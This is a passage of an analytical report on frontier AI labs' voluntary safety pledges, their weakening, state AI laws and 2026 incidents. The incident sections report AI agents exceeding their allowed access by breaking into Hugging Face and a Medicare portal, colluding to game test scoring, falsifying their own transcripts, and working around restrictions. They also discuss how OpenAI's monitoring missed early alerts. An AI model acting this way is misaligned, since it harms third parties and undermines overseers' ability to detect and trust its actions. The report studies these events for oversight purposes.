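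Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement on the same day. It said its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also said that the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety. Some later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve, because the research institute RAND had judged the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would violate the policy's spirit.

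Competition was the plainer reason. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, as Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member compared the old rule to being tied to the mast. The rule did not bind Anthropic that tightly, because nobody else had the power to hold the company to it.

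The company withdrew the promise before having to act on it. It wrote that the situation it was worried about, in which it paused while less careful developers raced on, "has not yet arisen". Withdrawing the promise is arguably more honest than breaking it, but the result is much the same for anyone who had relied on it.

Anthropic had also signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The revised policy is in tension with that promise, although each company chooses its own thresholds.

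If Anthropic's account is right, the old policy changed what the company did while it was in force. To meet the third safety level, Anthropic developed filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold, and it described the cost as reasonable. The promise therefore seems to have worked while it was affordable, and the company gave up the part that might cost too much.

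### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

OpenAI had already made its rules depend on what its competitors did. In December 2023 it promised not to release any model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards. In April 2025 it replaced the framework containing that promise, and wrote in its summary of the changes that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

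OpenAI said it would make the adjustment only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

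The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once Brackwater has released a model that helps people make pathogens, a similar model from Larkfield adds less danger than the first did, because anyone who wants that help can already get it. So the worse a rival behaves, the more easily Larkfield can show that relaxing its own rules adds little risk. The duty to announce the adjustment is still useful because it gives outsiders a specific event to watch for.

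The change came shortly after reports that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI published the clause itself and described it as a response to shifts among frontier developers.

OpenAI's requirements stay in force until a rival does something reckless and OpenAI announces that it is adjusting them. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if the company has evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. OpenAI therefore promises more about what it will do in a close race, although Anthropic publishes more about how it reaches its decisions.

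### Telling learning from retreat

Companies defend such changes by pointing out that nobody in 2023 knew what the models of 2026 would be like. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and in the first version it compared the job to "building the airplane while flying it". The defence is fair in general, because a framework that still required the tests of 2023 would be useless.

Anthropic says it will try not to lower the goals in its public safety roadmap "simply because we are unable to achieve them", and the same rule can help in judging changes to any commitment. A change counts as learning if the company found that the danger was smaller than it thought, or that a safeguard or test didn't work, and as retreat if the danger is the same and the promise has only become harder to keep. A quick check is whether the company's reason for the change would still hold if it had no competitors.

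| Commitment | Before | After | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pausing (2026) | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals are careful | A lone pause would let the least careful set the pace |
| Anthropic, testing (2024) | Full assessment after three months of improvements to a model | After six months | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
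| Anthropic, theft of weights (2025) | Level 3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state | At this level, misuse is likelier through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft |
| OpenAI, release (2025) | No release above "medium" risk after safeguards | "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival is reckless | The frontier may shift |
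| Anthropic, reporting (2026) | Reports on particular thresholds and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | An early version had proved useful |

Anthropic loosened its three-month testing schedule, saying it had pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them. That reason concerns how to measure danger, and it would apply even to a company with no rivals. The looser schedule could still miss a sudden jump in a model's abilities.

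The change on theft is harder to judge. Anthropic's argument about risk is plausible, since a few employees could steal a model but thousands of users could try to get around its filters. But the company narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it declared the standard in force. It may have found a real mistake in its rule, or it may have been about to miss it, and the timing fits both explanations. An outside reviewer who had seen the security team's records could have determined which was true.

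Dropping the pause fails the test, because Anthropic attributes it to "a collective action problem". The company argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe by giving the lead to developers with weaker protections. If so, the old promise was a mistake even if it had been easy to keep. But in its own account of 2023, Anthropic says it already expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped that governments would have stepped in by then. By 2026 it had learned that governments hadn't, which is a fact about politics rather than about the models.

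The same rewrite removed a rule about Anthropic's conduct but added rules requiring it to explain its decisions. The company now has to publish its reasons for believing that a model's benefits justify its risks, and it must seek a public outside review if a report covers highly capable models and omits important information. In February, none of its models required such a review.

Frequent revisions make all this hard to follow. Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July. Its website has marked-up comparisons for most revisions, but none for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite.

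### The statement before the share sale

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and other signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges".

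The signatories included people who agree on little else. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nobel and Turing prize winners alongside Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement that wants AI to advance faster. Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears that advanced AI will kill everyone, also signed. Some signers, including xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, run AI companies and may have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic, though that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

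Anthropic weakened its pledges, as its own documents show. The charge that it did so quietly is harder to defend for the February revision, which Anthropic published with a long explanation while its executives talked to TIME. The charge fits the 2025 change to the security rules better, because the public record of that change is a paragraph in a list at the end of a technical policy.

The critics also pointed to Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company told investors about a "virtuous cycle" where each version of its model Claude helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told The National that the company's leaders warned of extinction in public while boasting to investors about the same technology (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). Anthropic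 did not immediately comment. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, which is a separate matter from whether the company kept its promises.

### Promises that slipped without a rewrite

Some companies missed their commitments. Google and the other Seoul signatories promised to be transparent with the public about how they were managing the risks of their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly in late March 2025 but didn't publish its first safety document for the model until about three weeks later. It had called the release experimental, but many people were using the model by then, so the label did little to justify the delay.

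xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It let the deadline pass without comment and published the final version in August. In July it released its Grok 4 model with no public safety report. The Midas Project and researchers at rival companies drew attention to these lapses, which anyone could see because the documents were missing. Each promise required only some writing, and the companies were still late when a product launch competed for the same people's attention. Mistral and Z.ai, as the scorecards found, were later still.

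OpenAI made its most expensive early promise in July 2023, when it created a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. AI developers compete for computing power, and any chips the team used were unavailable to product teams. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for smaller amounts.

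Outsiders would probably not have learned of this if Leike had stayed. The promise was nearly impossible to audit because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 or how much the team used. The four years had not yet ended either, so no one could strictly show that the company had missed its target.

### The six-week delay

The best-known counterexample came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights.

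Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and was moving technical staff to safety work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wrote that no incident had forced the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

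The February policy doesn't obviously require any of this. Amodei presented the delay as a new and higher standard, so the delay is stronger evidence that a company will sometimes slow down without a law than that written promises make it do so.

Readers of the announcement on the forum LessWrong immediately asked whether anything had slowed down, since Anthropic might have just finished one large training run and been due for a gap anyway. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on techtrenches.dev, pointed out that no outsider had seen the original November date or would see the new run begin. But the blogger found better evidence in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, where the company had already told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the blogger believes that the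 company did change its schedule.

The filing also shows that Anthropic had made its decision at least three weeks before the statement appeared. The decision was therefore not a response to the statement, although Anthropic announced it twelve days afterward, in November.

It is unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Amodei described "costly delays", but the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. An index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy shares. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, though they plainly didn't treat it as a disaster. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the models it was selling that winter, on 9 November as usual.

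### How much time it bought

In the same essay, Amodei promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company calls the policy an experiment. The pause is meant to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, added both measures to its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives separate estimates based on the group's latest model. Most of the figures assume that the waiting period stays in place for as long as AI progress is rapid.

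| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Six weeks shrink to two or three days because pretraining is only one part of the work. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving other stages of training and running experiments with existing models. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and all the results are medians of wide ranges. The wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, though researchers can still use the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

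These estimates measure how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, but Anthropic gave a somewhat different purpose for the delay. Six more weeks to protect the weights could make theft less likely even if progress continued at full speed, though nobody outside the company has measured that benefit. The evidence on speed is unfavorable to Anthropic. After reviewing internal data at Anthropic's invitation, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

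### Models held back

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June. Amodei wrote in October, as quoted by techtrenches.dev, that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic gave up more in those four months, which few people outside the industry noticed, than in the six weeks that made headlines.

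OpenAI's actions were more direct responses to problems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents had forced it to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. The second case is more encouraging because managers acted on staff objections before the rollout was complete. The staged release of GPT-5.6 in June was different because the government had asked for it.

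None of these decisions followed a rule that outsiders could have used to predict them. When Anthropic announced an earlier, temporary slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company that slows down at its own discretion can speed up again whenever it judges best. Adler added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing, so he doubted that the companies were using the extra time well.

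### What rivals copied

Anthropic's larger claim is that voluntary promises spread. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and describes how it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

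Some evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that voluntary promises influence what companies do. In December 2023, three months after Anthropic published the first scaling policy, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which credits other organisations for publishing such policies and encourages the rest of the industry to do the same. OpenAI also presented the framework as one way of meeting its July 2023 commitments to the White House. This is about as close as the record comes to a company saying that a voluntary promise, its own or a rival's, changed what it did. Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024.

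On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI made a similar promise within days, and at the end of the month the Accord called for outside auditors or evaluators at all six signatories. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full "employee-like access" it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

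Companies can also follow their rivals in weakening commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its competitors' conduct. Ten months later, Anthropic did the same with its promise to delay. There is no evidence that one followed the other, but both companies gave the same kind of reason. The stronger commitments that rivals have copied from each other, such as publishing a framework or giving evaluators access, are relatively easy to meet.

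Amodei doesn't rely on companies imitating one another when commitments are expensive. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily promised to wait 14. In the same essay, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

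## What the 2026 incidents show about detection and disclosure

During 2026, AI agents from several developers got into or misused other people's computer systems, mostly while the developers were testing the agents. These incidents provide a test of oversight that scorecards can't, because something had definitely gone wrong in each one and it is possible to ask who noticed, how long they took and whom they told.

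The table covers three cases, with the days since the event in brackets. The dates for the Hugging Face break-in come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Those for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) put in order. The third case comes from Anthropic's October report and Fortune's coverage of it.

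| Event | Who detected it | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July, by Hugging Face (5 days); 21 July, by OpenAI (10 days) |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September, by the prime minister (97 days) |
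| Anthropic's Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic | About two months later | 9 October (70 to 100 days) |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the Medicare delay as 84 days, counting from 18 June in US time to 10 September in Australian time. With both dates in Australian time, the delay is 83 days.

A victim found one of the three incidents, and the developers found the others weeks after they happened. Outside evaluators found none of them first, but their job isn't to watch for break-ins. They work at a developer for a few weeks on agreed questions.

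### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Three times before any agent reached Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's staff or tools detected signs of the trouble that led to the breach.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | Timing relative to 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages | About six weeks before |
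| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test | 14 days before |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage, and then evidence that somebody had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later | 8 days after |

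Even the last alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier, without knowing whose model was behind it, and had reported it to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI, worried as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's responders discovered the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, then learned that it had already done so because they were the ones its attacker had stolen (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

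In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The statement credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its side, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that OpenAI caught that breach too.

The failure was mostly in judgement and communication. The monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but staff let one test continue and resumed others within two days, and the people in charge didn't know what another team had seen in May. An auditor who checked only whether the tools were "operating as intended", as the Accord puts it, might have passed them. To catch such a failure, an audit would have to trace individual alerts to the decisions people made about them.

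OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is writing rules that define which agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who can pause a model or notify an affected party. These are sensible changes, though nobody outside the company has published a check of whether they work. After attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its practice so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

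### Where the 97 days went

The agent that breached the Medicare portal was working on a question about medical spending in an internal OpenAI test. It retrieved non-public files, though neither OpenAI nor the Australian government found evidence that it had reached patients' records.

The public did not hear of the incident for 97 days. Nobody knew about it for the first 54 days, and only OpenAI knew for the next 29. The prime minister announced it 14 days after OpenAI's email.

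OpenAI found the breach by reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It then emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first read the email about 35 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it four days later.

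The Australian government was also slow, and its systems had never detected the intrusion. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation would look into why. In the tabled messages, officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

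OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it made the connection, but took 29 days to tell Australia. It may have acted faster with Hugging Face because that attack was recent and far more serious. It may also have done so because Hugging Face was already close to an answer, having found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, while Services Australia suspected nothing. Two cases can't settle which explanation is right, but the second is more worrying because a victim who suspects nothing depends entirely on the developer to tell it.

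In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police's website on unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and had no reason to revisit it until Anthropic told them about it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's report of 9 October described other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

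OpenAI has also disclosed a growing number of smaller cases. On 20 July, the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, it said it had paused an unreleased model that got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It disclosed six more cases in September, and by 16 October Fortune counted 19, most of them from May or June. Jose and Thomas note that several of the disclosures came well after the events.

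### What outside investigators added

OpenAI was under pressure to explain the Hugging Face breach. Three days after its announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report but given no date. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and both sides published on 26 August.

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the two groups had seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents hid what they were doing. OpenAI had added one of the questions, on whether the design of the test contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's own investigation.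 It covered events from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later.

The outside investigation didn't cover detection. The late-May observation came before the period it examined and the 19 July alert came after, and none of its questions concerned how staff had handled the alerts in between. Everything the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company deserves credit for publishing them, but nobody independent has confirmed that the list is complete.

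The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI said in a July statement that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. If the agents had only wanted answers, a developer could prevent a repeat by keeping the answers out of reach, but that would do little to stop agents from trying to deceive whoever grades them.

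The investigators also checked whether their evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their last visit, they received a fuller set produced by a simple search. To test that set, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript they held. They estimated that agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor could use this method on any company's records if the company hands over both the messages and the transcripts.

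They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they spotted were obvious trials of the technique, and they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Investigators rely on transcripts to work out what an agent did, so this finding matters for later audits.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used, although the investigators said they had flagged any cut that mattered to their conclusions. They couldn't run the main model themselves. The material was far too long for three people to read in six days, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. The investigators caught several of its errors and could not rule out that it had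 deliberately misled them.

In late July, METR had called for independent researchers to lead or closely review such investigations, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigation a month later included neither kind of access. The two groups' separate test of OpenAI's monitoring that summer addressed detection more directly and found gaps.

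### When the evaluator causes the incident

Testing for dangerous abilities often means switching off safeguards, and testers may make mistakes. Meta disclosed an incident caused by a misconfiguration by the evaluator Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its own tests.

After the Hugging Face breach, METR (2026) searched its own evaluations. It found no evidence in an initial scan that agents had hacked third parties, and it promised a fuller account. In the same post, it described two security incidents of a more ordinary kind, in which outsiders tried to get into METR's systems. In one, in March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case.

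With the employee-like access that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised, a small non-profit evaluator might hold secrets that would be easier to steal from it than from the developer. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to ask about an evaluator's security before giving it access. This risk doesn't justify excluding outside evaluators, since the two worst known incidents of the year happened inside a developer's own testing programme.

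The Accord has no reporting rules, so auditors are also free to keep quiet about their own errors. In Irregular's case, the developer made the disclosure. If disclosure would embarrass both the evaluator and the developer, neither would have much reason to speak first.

### Two readings of the same disclosures

Defenders of voluntary oversight can cite this record as evidence that OpenAI was not trying to hide its incidents. OpenAI notified Hugging Face within a day of the decisive alert and told the public the next day. It published a 37-page account of its own failures and let outsiders publish another 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It then searched for other cases that nobody had complained about. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day on computing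 to search for more cases in runs going back to November 2025.

Critics can reply that every disclosure also records a failed control. The tests were supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI had three warnings. It began the large search only after the Hugging Face breach, which Hugging Face itself detected. OpenAI would probably have found its part in that breach even if Hugging Face had not, because its own alert led it to the stolen credentials. But by then the Medicare breach had gone unnoticed for a month, and nothing suggests that anyone would otherwise have looked for it.

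The critics' other point, that outsiders can see only the cases that companies or victims chose to reveal, is harder to answer. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no incidents involving the country's government websites, but the public can't tell whether there were none or its search missed them. Jose and Thomas report that Google has also disclosed incidents in which its agents accessed outside systems. A developer that had disclosed nothing might have better controls than OpenAI, or it might not have looked for incidents.

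The evidence supports defenders of voluntary oversight on companies' willingness to disclose, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic after July, but it supports critics on detection. In the Medicare case, detection took 54 days and OpenAI waited another 29 to disclose, so prompter disclosure alone would have removed only about a third of the delay.

Companies may not remain this willing to disclose incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's own list of missed warnings looks like useful evidence for that claim. The risk of lawsuits gives developers a reason to improve their controls, but it may also lead their lawyers to advise publishing less next time.

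### Why the incidents give no rate

The number of incidents a company publishes is the product of how many times its agents ran, how often a run went wrong, what share of the failures the company detected, and what share of those it disclosed. Only the failure rate measures how safe the agents are, so published counts alone do not show which developer's agents are safer.

Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, runs 10 million agent sessions in a year and 100 of them go wrong. It detects 80 of these and publishes them all. Its rival Brackwater runs 1 million sessions, of which 50 go wrong, and it detects and publishes five. Larkfield has published 16 times as many incidents, but Brackwater's agents go wrong five times as often, once in 20,000 sessions compared with once in 100,000. A newspaper that ranked the two companies by published incidents would wrongly make Larkfield look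 less safe, and would penalize it for searching harder.

The public record does not include the denominator, which in this example is the number of sessions. The closest available figure is OpenAI's statement that its review covered "billions" of evaluation and training runs. Dividing the number of incidents by that figure would give a very low rate, but it could be falsely reassuring because most of those runs may have given the agent no opportunity to reach an outside system.

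The counts also measure different things. OpenAI lists 19 cases and has notified about 100 organisations. METR's May report documented 44 incidents at several companies, including faked results that harmed no one outside the companies. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident or as 700 misbehaving agents.

The METR and Redwood investigation did measure one rate. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% quickly joined in. That is alarming, but it covers only agents that had already found the board, in a hacking test where many tasks were impossible and the usual safeguards were off. OpenAI later repeated the test and found that agents' tendency to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Neither figure gives the rate in ordinary use.

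A developer could estimate how many incidents its records contain, including those its staff missed, with a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and fish again. The share of marked fish in the second catch is roughly the share of the lake's fish that they caught the first time. Suppose Larkfield's staff search a month of logs and find 40 incidents. An outside team searches the same logs without seeing the staff's list and finds 30, of which 20 are on it. The staff therefore found about two thirds of the incidents, so the total is about 60.

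The estimate is reliable only if the two searches are independent. If both teams used the same AI model to read the logs, they would tend to miss the same incidents and the estimate would be too low. METR and Redwood had to use OpenAI's model to read OpenAI's records, so a serious attempt would need a different model and access to all the logs.

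## What differs where the duty is legal

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to do several things they had already promised to do, and the European Union has its own rules for them. Comparing the laws with the promises should show what a legal duty adds. The texts are public and detailed, but the oldest state law took effect only in January 2026, and much of what it requires companies to report is confidential.

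### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators accepted a rewrite. Her opening proposal copied California's law almost verbatim, and legislators negotiated a few stricter rules back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect in 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

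Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law is the first in the country to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it otherwise has "the same core regulatory template" as the other two laws.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so they cover more models. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act describes these duties only broadly, and the details are in a code of practice that companies can choose to sign. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, compares the code with state bills and voluntary commitments.

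| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | The same | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, and others the EU's AI Office designates |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | A safety framework, possibly in summary (under the code) |
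| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24, in the engrossed bill | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (under the code) |
| Outside check | Optional; the developer reports how far it used one | The same | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York in the engrossed bill | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

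The Illinois deadlines and penalties come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, meaning the text that one chamber had passed. CSIS lists a 15-day deadline for Illinois, the same as California's.

All three states require the safety framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. A developer can leave out trade secrets but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

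The largest difference from voluntary practice is that a large developer breaks the law if it "fails to comply with its own" framework. The company writes its own safety rules, and the state can sue it for breaking them. The company can still change the rules, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause had been part of its legal framework in 2026, Anthropic could have been fined for breaking it. But it could still have dropped the promise, as it did that February, and would only have had to explain why.

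This arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to finish six named tests before release clearly breaks that promise if it releases after five, but it is almost impossible to show that a developer broke a promise to do "appropriate testing." Anthropic removed its most demanding promise eight weeks after California's law took effect, but it gave mostly other reasons, so it is unclear how much the law influenced the decision.

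California also protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate it. The law does not list outside evaluators, so it might not have helped the two former OpenAI employees who believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators.

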